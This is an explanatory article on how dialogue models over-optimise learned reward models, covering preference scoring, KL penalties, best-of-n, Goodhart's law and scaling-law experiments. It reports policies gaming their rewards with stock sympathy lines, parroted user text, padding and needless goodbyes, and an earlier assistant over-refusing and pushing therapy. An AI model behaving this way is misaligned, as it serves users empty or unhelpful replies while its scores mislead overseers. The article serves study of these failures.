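# Over-optimisation of single-criterion reward models in dialogue systems

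## What is a learned reward model, and what is over-optimisation?

Meta trained one version of its chatbot partly to earn heart reactions from users. That version said "bye" about four times as often as a version trained without the hearts, sometimes turn after turn in conversations that were still going. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the fact that users tend to give hearts when they are ending a conversation.

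The developers wanted replies that people value. No program can compute that value directly, so they trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a reply was to earn a heart, and used the estimate as a target. This estimate is a proxy score. It stands in for true quality, which is how good the reply is by the standard the developers care about. Over-optimisation is training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

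### From a reply to a score

A dialogue model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the conversation so far, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. The model therefore assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to each possible reply *y* to a conversation *x*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call such a rule a policy. Training a policy to imitate human text makes it fluent, but to make it prefer one fluent reply over another, developers need a further signal of which is better.

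Researchers first wrote the reward signal by hand. Chatbots of the mid-2010s fell back on "I don't know", and two copies of the same chatbot could get stuck repeating "See you later" to each other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to fix this with a reward that combined three formulas. The first penalised replies likely to draw any of eight listed dull answers, the second penalised a speaker for repeating the meaning of its own last turn, and the third, which carried half of the total weight, measured how well the reply fitted the preceding turns. They included the third because they already saw that a chatbot could otherwise game the reward, scoring highly with ungrammatical or incoherent replies. *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) proposed replacing hand-made criteria with feedback from people during the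 conversation, but a different line of work prevailed. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it from a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of a program playing Atari games, through the first language models trained on human preferences in 2019, to ChatGPT, whose makers credited the technique at its launch.

That technique relies on comparisons. A person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that this is much easier than writing an ideal reply from scratch. In a real example from the survey, one model was asked who the South African president was and answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The rater chose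 the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The data record only that it won, not which of these qualities led to the choice. Some early projects let raters express the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but kept only the winner.

To turn many such choices into a score, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

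P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, that the rater prefers the first reply. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability because only the difference matters. A score of 5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another reply's score.

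The reward model itself is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the whole set of comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater did choose the first reply and 1.31 if the rater chose the second, so surprising choices move the model most. The formula has a cost that is easy to miss. A 73% preference might mean that every rater leans mildly one way, or that raters fall into two camps with opposite tastes, and the fitted score is the same in both cases. (Meta's reward model skipped comparisons and predicted a yes-or-no label, heart or no heart.)

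### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-*n*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy draws *n* replies to the same message, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest proxy score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable; then the cycle repeats, many thousands of times. Since the reward model is imperfect, Liu and colleagues warn that an unrestrained policy may drift far from where it began and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Developers therefore subtract a charge for drift. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

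(expected proxy score of π's replies) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reward training, and β is a coefficient that the developers set. Lambert describes this KL penalty as the most popular restraint as of 2026.

KL divergence measures how far the policy's reply probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To compute it, take each reply, find the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes it than the reference model did, and average these over the replies that the policy now gives. Imagine a chatbot with only two possible replies, a follow-up question and a farewell. The reference model gives the question 90% of the time and the farewell 10%. After training, the split is 50–50. The divergence is

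0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51 nats

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. Had the reference model given the farewell only 1% of the time, the same 50–50 split would have come to 1.61 nats. The charge is heaviest where the policy puts weight on replies that the reference model hardly ever gave.

The same toy chatbot shows what β does. Lambert shows that the policy that maximises the objective multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(score / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the reference probabilities are again 90% for the question and 10% for the farewell, and the farewell scores one point more, the best policy says farewell 23% of the time when β is 1, 45% when it is 0.5, and 86% when it is 0.25. These percentages are the same whether or not the farewell was a good reply, because the penalty controls how closely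 the policy follows the score but doesn't correct errors in the score.

Best-of-*n* also has a divergence, even though the policy stays fixed, because the replies users see no longer follow the original probabilities. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate this divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Picking the best of 4 replies gives 0.64 nats, and picking the best of 1,000 gives only about 5.9.

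### One number, two meanings

People use "single-criterion reward" to mean different things. Some mean a score for one narrow attribute, such as how positive a reply sounds. Such a score doesn't measure accuracy, so equally cheerful true and false replies score the same, and training on it does not favour the true one. Han and colleagues say that their own heart predictor, used alone, would over-weight a narrow dimension that mainly captures positive tone. Developers can at least anticipate this failure, because they know what they left out of the score.

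Others mean an overall preference score, the kind that comparisons produce, which folds accuracy, warmth, clarity, safety and everything else that swayed the raters into one number. Here the omission is harder to see. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the folding as lossy compression: very different replies land on the same score, and a valid proof may come out level with a fabricated one. Suppose, to make it concrete, that a reward model in effect adds up accuracy and warmth. A reply with 4 points for accuracy and 2 for warmth ties with one that has 2 and 4. If the policy can gain warmth more cheaply than accuracy, training will buy warmth, and the total will go up whether or not accuracy holds. On this account a broad score is no protection in itself. It has more of what people care about inside it, but the exchange rates between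 those things are implicit, and nobody chose them. (The 2016 reward of Li and colleagues was also one number made from several, though its weights were at least written down.)

### Neither overfitting nor quite the same as reward hacking

Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert distinguishes the two by what is measured. In overfitting, results on the same task diverge between old and new data. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning the proxy score, even in new conversations, but the score itself is flawed. Testing on new messages with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem, and a different measure, such as human judgement, is needed. A reward model can also overfit its own comparisons, which makes it a worse target. Gao and colleagues suggest treating overfitting as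 a special case of the same law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

The term "reward hacking" is used less consistently. Wang and colleagues list over-optimisation among its synonyms and related terms, while Gao and colleagues class over-optimisation as a special case of it. It is clearer to give the two terms separate meanings. A reward hack is a particular behaviour that earns a high proxy score without the quality the score was meant to measure, such as the needless goodbye. Over-optimisation is the period of training in which quality falls as the score rises. A policy can learn a small hack, such as adding a few unnecessary exclamation marks, while its replies are still improving overall.

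Both terms assume that true quality is known, but in practice it is not. Raters sometimes choose something that only looks right. Gao and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Even a reward model that predicted such raters' choices perfectly would still be a flawed target for optimisation.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that, in monetary policy, a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later; *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes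 four ways a measure can fail, which the slogan leaves unspecified, and Gao and colleagues apply them to reward models.

In the regressional form, the proxy score is true quality plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. The top scorer among a thousand replies tends to be both good and overrated. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a reply that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Higher scores still mean better replies on average, so this form alone cannot make quality fall, but that conclusion does not hold for every distribution of errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove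 that which law holds depends on how often very large errors occur.

In the extremal form, optimisation leads the policy to produce replies unlike any that the raters compared. For example, one kind sentence improved the replies in the training data, so the reward model gives its highest score to a reply made up entirely of kind sentences. Gao and colleagues expect this form to be the main cause of the falls in quality they measured.

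The causal form arises when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Farewells received hearts because they came at the end of conversations that had gone well, but saying goodbye does not make a conversation go well. Gao and colleagues similarly note that informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

The adversarial form requires an agent with its own goal. Users who discover that hearts steer a chatbot could give them to rule-breaking replies to get more such replies. The policy might also be that agent, manipulating whatever scores it. Gao and colleagues left that case out because they judged the models they studied in 2022 too weak for such strategies, but warned that their measured trends might break down once models were capable of them. Four years later, Wang and colleagues count manipulation of the scoring model among the ways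 current systems hack their rewards.

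## What does an over-optimised chatbot do?

In the simplest failures, the chatbot happens on a reply that scores well in almost any conversation, and training makes that reply more likely until the chatbot gives it where it makes no sense. These failures don't require the chatbot to manipulate the reward model.

### Stock replies, parrots and templates

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for such replies. Because human graders are slow and expensive, researchers had built several models that grade chatbot replies automatically. Deriu and colleagues used six of these graders as reward models and trained Blenderbot, then one of the best chatbots, against each by reinforcement learning. They used three collections of conversations: DailyDialog (everyday exchanges), Empathetic Dialogues (people describing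 emotional experiences) and PersonaChat (strangers who each play a short character description). For each pairing of grader and collection, they did ten runs of 7,500 updates and kept the run with the highest proxy score. Their algorithm included no KL penalty.

The policy almost always ended up with one of three strategies: sending a fixed response whatever the user had said, repeating the user's words with small changes, or filling a template with words from the conversation. The table shows the average proxy scores of some of these strategies, alongside the scores of human-written replies and of Blenderbot before this training.

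| Collection | Grader | What the policy learned to send | Score | Human replies | Blenderbot before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | BlenderLM | "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" | 0.333 | 0.264 | 0.087 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | ATT | A fixed outburst about feeling "SO SO ASHAmed" | 0.731 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
| DailyDialog | MAUDE | A good wish, then "What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.898 | 0.664 |
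| DailyDialog | USR (retrieval) | The user's own words | 0.998 | 0.928 | 0.440 |
| PersonaChat | ATT | Exclamation marks, asterisks and a swear word | 0.813 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | USR (full) | A template ending in an apology and a question | 7.240 | 7.611 | 7.645 |

The sympathetic sentence in the top row would suit someone whose dog has died but not someone who has just won a prize, yet it outscored the human replies even when sent to every speaker in the test set. The policy used this sentence in 47% of its replies, and in a different run it used the question about the car in 99%. The policy could also respond to good news with sympathy. When one speaker reported that a presentation had gone well and that being prepared had brought confidence, the policy denied having gained any confidence and added "i'm sorry to hear that. what do you mean by that?" The grader gave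 this reply 9.068, well above the human average.

Each habit fits what its grader measures. BlenderLM uses a language model to rate how probable a reply is, and sympathy followed by an open question is a probable reply to many messages. The retrieval version of USR learned to tell a conversation's real next turn from a random one. Real next turns tend to share words with what came before, so it probably scores copied text as relevant. Deriu and colleagues tested this weakness by pasting the conversation back as the reply, and the copy scored higher than human replies in 12 of the 18 pairings. On the full version of USR, the copy scored far higher than the template the policy had learned, so training had missed a better exploit.

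The researchers chose these graders for their reported agreement with human ratings, but agreement was uneven when they collected fresh ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking, the retrieval version of USR scored between 0.52 and 0.61, while BlenderLM scored only 0.287 on Empathetic Dialogues. ATT scored slightly below zero on PersonaChat, so it is not very surprising that gibberish got high scores from it. The parrot is more worrying because it exploited a grader that tracked human ratings rather well.

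### How bad replies come to score well

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, distinguish three ways a bad output can get a high score. They used small text generators instead of chatbots, which let them plant a flaw in the reward model's data and see how the flaw affected training.

Noise, meaning mistakes in the labels, is one cause of over-optimisation. The researchers tested this with Sudoku because a program can check every answer. The generator received the first part of a completed grid as a string of digits and had to supply the rest. The reward model learned from a million grids, half of them labelled "valid", but 500 of those (0.05% of the data) were actually invalid. All 500 ended in a 7, and no other grid in the data did. The reward model classified 99.3% of new grids correctly, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending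 in 7 that the researchers tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. The reward model's average score had risen above 0.8 out of 1, which should have meant that at least 80% of the grids were valid, but fewer than 15% were. A generator that only imitated the "valid" examples, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

Careful labels can also mislead a reward model when a harmless feature happens to accompany good work. Pang and colleagues call this a naturally occurring spurious correlation. They took Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, and trained a reward model to predict whether each word was free of error. The experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."). By the end of reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. Their overlap with human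 translations, measured by the standard metric BLEU, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a translator trained only by imitation. In another run the spurious feature was the word "conduct", and in one translation, countries that had reported Zika transmission "have been able to conduct the evidence". The researchers suspect that banning such words might not help much, because training could reinforce other features that are harder to spot. Meta's farewells are another example, since the hearts were not mislabelled.

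The remaining route is covariate shift, in which the policy writes text unlike any in the reward model's data, where the scores are more or less arbitrary. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser against a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of news articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs had one or two. A nearly empty summary contains nothing false, and the classifier's data had no examples showing that such a summary is useless. The strings of punctuation in the PersonaChat run look like the same problem.

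### Length

The best-measured case of over-optimisation in assistant models is answer length. Longer answers are often more informative, so a policy that writes more isn't necessarily exploiting the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how much of the gain from reward training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons: human ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and machine-generated preferences between conversational replies.

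On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the proxy score rose within each band, where length was nearly constant. Those rises accounted for 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from answers moving into longer bands. Rises within bands accounted for 27% of the gain for conversational replies and 53% for technical answers, which were already close to the maximum length before training.

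Then they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy for approaching a target length. Judges preferred the resulting answers to the general questions over the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward model. On conversational replies, the length formula won 64% of the time and the learned reward model 63%. The judges were themselves language models and may have favoured longer answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave longer text than the length formula did and won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to fill the space with descriptive text.

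Raters only mildly preferred longer answers, choosing them 55.7% of the time in the general-question data. Yet among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and proxy score was 0.72. To find out why the reward model favoured length so much more strongly than the raters did, Singhal and colleagues tracked its confidence in each comparison during training. On most comparisons, its confidence stayed near zero. The few it learned to predict with confidence were largely ones where the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer. The raters' other criteria were apparently much harder to learn than length.

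Some newer reward models penalise long answers instead of favouring them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer and a short correct one, both under 200 words on average, and a wordy correct one of nearly 480. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or wordy, but none of the five did. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but favoured it when it was wordy. Several of the leading models, whose makers had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers, marked wordy correct answers down, sometimes below short wrong ones.

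Other surface features raise scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it included a note of doubt. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding cheerful and certain, whether or not its answers are correct.

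### The same reply for everyone

A fixed response is an extreme loss of variety, and milder losses are common. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from a model before and after reward training. Reward training made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning. It also made summaries of different posts a little more alike, which suggests a house style regardless of input. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 samples did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model cannot be the sole cause of that effect. Raising the KL penalty made summaries of the same post even less varied.

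Part of the narrowing comes from the objective itself. Suppose 60% of people prefer joke A, 40% prefer joke B, and the reference model tells each equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the jokes' scores differ by about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective tells joke A 98% of the time. The reward model has captured the 60–40 split exactly, but the optimisation amplifies the majority's preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a general proof of this for populations with conflicting preferences.

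Raters' preference for familiar text also narrows a chatbot's replies. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. When judging helpfulness, the raters tended to prefer the more familiar reply, meaning the one to which a language model without preference training assigned a higher probability. If the reward includes a bonus for familiarity, with weight α, the best policy raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β before adjusting for quality. For example, suppose the reference model gives two equally good replies 60% and 40% of the time. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the power is 6 and the split becomes 92 to 8. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot answered five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about getting mugged.

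Reward training doesn't account for all of the lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety after each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, by comparing the meanings of 16 replies to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The chat version lost 38% of the base model's variety when it learned to imitate example replies, 23% when it was trained directly on preference comparisons, and 5% in reinforcement learning. The reasoning version lost 62% to imitation, possibly because its examples came from only two other models, and very little afterwards. The reinforcement learning in both versions rewarded checkable results rather than a learned score. Stock characters can also come from training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring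 stories about an Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data.

Narrowing does not always reduce quality, since some of the lost variety is wrong answers. In creative writing, 16 stories from the finished Olmo models had as much variety as about 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9, but a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A person who asks for one story is better off, but gets much the same story as everyone else who asks. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models instead vary more than the human text they are meant to match.

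In conversation, the harm is clearest when the reply should depend on the user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system trained with reinforcement learning to discover users' preferences by asking questions. It asked eight users, including a luthier, a doctor and an artist, the same three questions in the same order, even though their preferences had little in common.

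### Why a good ranking is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model by how often it picks the better of two ordinary replies. Pang and colleagues showed that a reward model can do well on familiar examples and still misjudge unfamiliar ones. They trained one only on Sudoku grids that ended in 1, and it classified 96.5% of new grids of that kind correctly. It wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. Reinforcement learning against this reward model then raised the average score above 0.8, though fewer than 10% of the generated grids were valid.

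A test set samples replies in proportion to how common they are, but training favours the replies that score highest. If the reference model gives a certain kind of bad reply once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by one point, a test on 10,000 ordinary replies would contain about one example, too few to noticeably change the measured accuracy. But with β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that kind of reply by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of the chatbot's replies.

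Ranking accuracy also does not measure how far apart the scores are. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, yet it has the same effect on the policy as halving β, which raised the farewell in the earlier toy chatbot from 23% of replies to 45%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make a related point about repairs. When developers remove one bias from a reward model, optimisation may exploit another instead, and they prove that no score computed on a fixed set of ordinary replies can rule this out, even if the true quality of each reply is known. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened a small model's answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. They recommend optimising against the repaired reward model first, then checking the resulting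 replies for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

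## How much optimisation is too much?

The most direct way to find out when training starts to do harm is to ask people to judge models optimised to different degrees. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained several policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the starting model than others, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

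An experiment like this yields only a few points on the curve, because each one needs a new batch of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges so that they could measure the whole curve and how it shifts with the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

### A large model in place of the raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built for OpenAI's InstructGPT, as the "gold" model, whose score is treated as true quality. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of replies, and the higher-scoring reply in each pair was marked as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-*n* and reinforcement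 learning without a KL penalty, and scored the replies with the gold model as optimisation progressed.

The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested groups of reward models in the same kind of set-up. They explain that the gap in size imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

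One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 replies, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 replies, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Scores are erratic on single questions but follow a smooth curve when averaged over many.

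### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had found, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the proxy score of Anthropic's dialogue assistant rose almost linearly with √KL for much of training. They point out that a small change to a policy alters its expected reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Taking the root makes both proportional to the size of the policy change.

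The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

R is the gain in gold score over the reference model. The coefficient *a* sets how steeply quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the method.

The researchers found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted the data, rather than deriving them from theory. They note that the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-*n* formula has passed a serious test on new data, though. The researchers chose it after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

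### From nats to numbers of replies

To use the best-of-*n* curve, a developer has to convert KL divergence into a number of replies. The formula given earlier, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, comes from a short argument about rankings.

Let *u* be the share of the reference model's replies that score lower than a given reply, so that a reply with *u* = 0.9 beats 90% of them. For one random draw, *u* is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws lands below *u* only if all *n* of them do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The corresponding density is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, and this is the factor by which best-of-*n* changes the probability of a reply at position *u*. With *n* = 4, the very best replies become four times as probable and a middling one half as probable. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the replies that win:

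KL = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

since the average of ln *u* over the winners is −1/*n*.

This divergence does not depend on the quality of the reward model, so a proxy that ranked replies at random would produce the same value as a perfect one. Developers can use it to measure how much they have optimised, but not whether the replies have improved.

The argument also assumes that the same reply almost never repeats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model has just two equally likely replies, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows indefinitely with n. For long, varied replies, the formula is close to the true divergence.

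With invented coefficients *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, R = *d* − 0.2*d*². Quality peaks where the slope, 1 − 0.4*d*, is zero, at *d* = 2.5, or *d*² = 6.25 nats. Setting ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* equal to 6.25 gives ln *n* = 7.25 − 1/*n*, and since 1/*n* is tiny, *n* is about e^7.25, or 1,400. Quality returns to its starting value at *d* = 5, where 1 − 0.2*d* = 0.

| Replies drawn (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in true quality |
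|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

With this proxy, the best of 16 replies already brings about four-fifths of the possible gain, and going far past the peak loses little of that gain. It would take about 200 billion replies to lose it all, far more than anyone will draw. The peak lies at *d* = *a*/2*b* and its height is *a*²/4*b*, so a worse proxy, with *b* doubled to 0.4, halves the best possible gain and moves the peak from 1,400 replies to about 12.

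For reinforcement learning, suppose that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. Quality then peaks at *d* = e, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, and returns to its starting value at *d* = e², or about 55 nats. For any coefficients, the reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and the best-of-*n* curve at four times. The reinforcement-learning decline looks gentler but is easier to reach, because each extra nat of best-of-*n* requires nearly three times as many replies, whereas in reinforcement learning without a penalty, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

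Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs far more nats than best-of-*n* to produce the same improvement or the same loss of quality. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes add to the divergence. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. KL values are also hard to compare between projects. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. In a later experiment with much smaller models, described below, the severe collapse came only beyond 200 nats.

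### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. For both methods, *b* fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in *b* as a sign that larger proxies are more robust on replies unlike those in the training comparisons.

More comparisons also helped, but the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, quality rose and over-optimisation shrank as comparisons were added, but the researchers found no simple rule relating the coefficients to the amount of data. Showing a proxy the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

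The policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than the one with 1.2 billion. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring, though the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

Policies trained with different KL penalties had about the same gold score at the same divergence, so a stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping early would. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

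The question about data stayed open until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They reason that if reply quality is normally distributed, the best of *n* replies is on average about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. The divergence is close to ln *n*, so the gain grows with its square root, as Gao and colleagues had observed for the early climb. The number of comparisons also limits the gain, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies, and a policy can't use them to do better than picking the best of those replies. The possible gain therefore grows with the square root of either the divergence or log *M*, whichever is smaller.

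Developers should therefore let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation produced. With clean labels, the square-root-of-log curve accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in that peak. It still fitted well when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so it is less certain that the peak follows this exact curve than that it grows slowly. They optimised by best-of-*n* and by reweighting a fixed pool of replies, and left actual policy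 training and human preferences for later work.

### A second reward model as the judge

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in a dialogue assistant without using a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. Then they trained the policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both.

At first the two reward models' scores agreed closely. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher score. The model trained on the other half of the raters' choices didn't show this excess, so it probably came from quirks in the comparisons used to train the first model. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger reward models were more robust. A gap between the scores is an early warning but doesn't prove that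 the replies have become worse. The test can also miss a mistake that both reward models share, because their scores will agree while the policy exploits it.

Many policies behind an earlier version of Bai and colleagues' assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers had collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies had climbed to the upper tail of the comparison data, while scores on requests for help were still well within the usual range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, probably because a flat refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.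 Even a single policy may therefore have no single point at which optimisation becomes excessive, if different kinds of conversation reach their peaks at different times.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), inverts the exp(score / β) rule described earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that any policy implies a score for each reply. The score is β times the logarithm of the reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the raters' choices.

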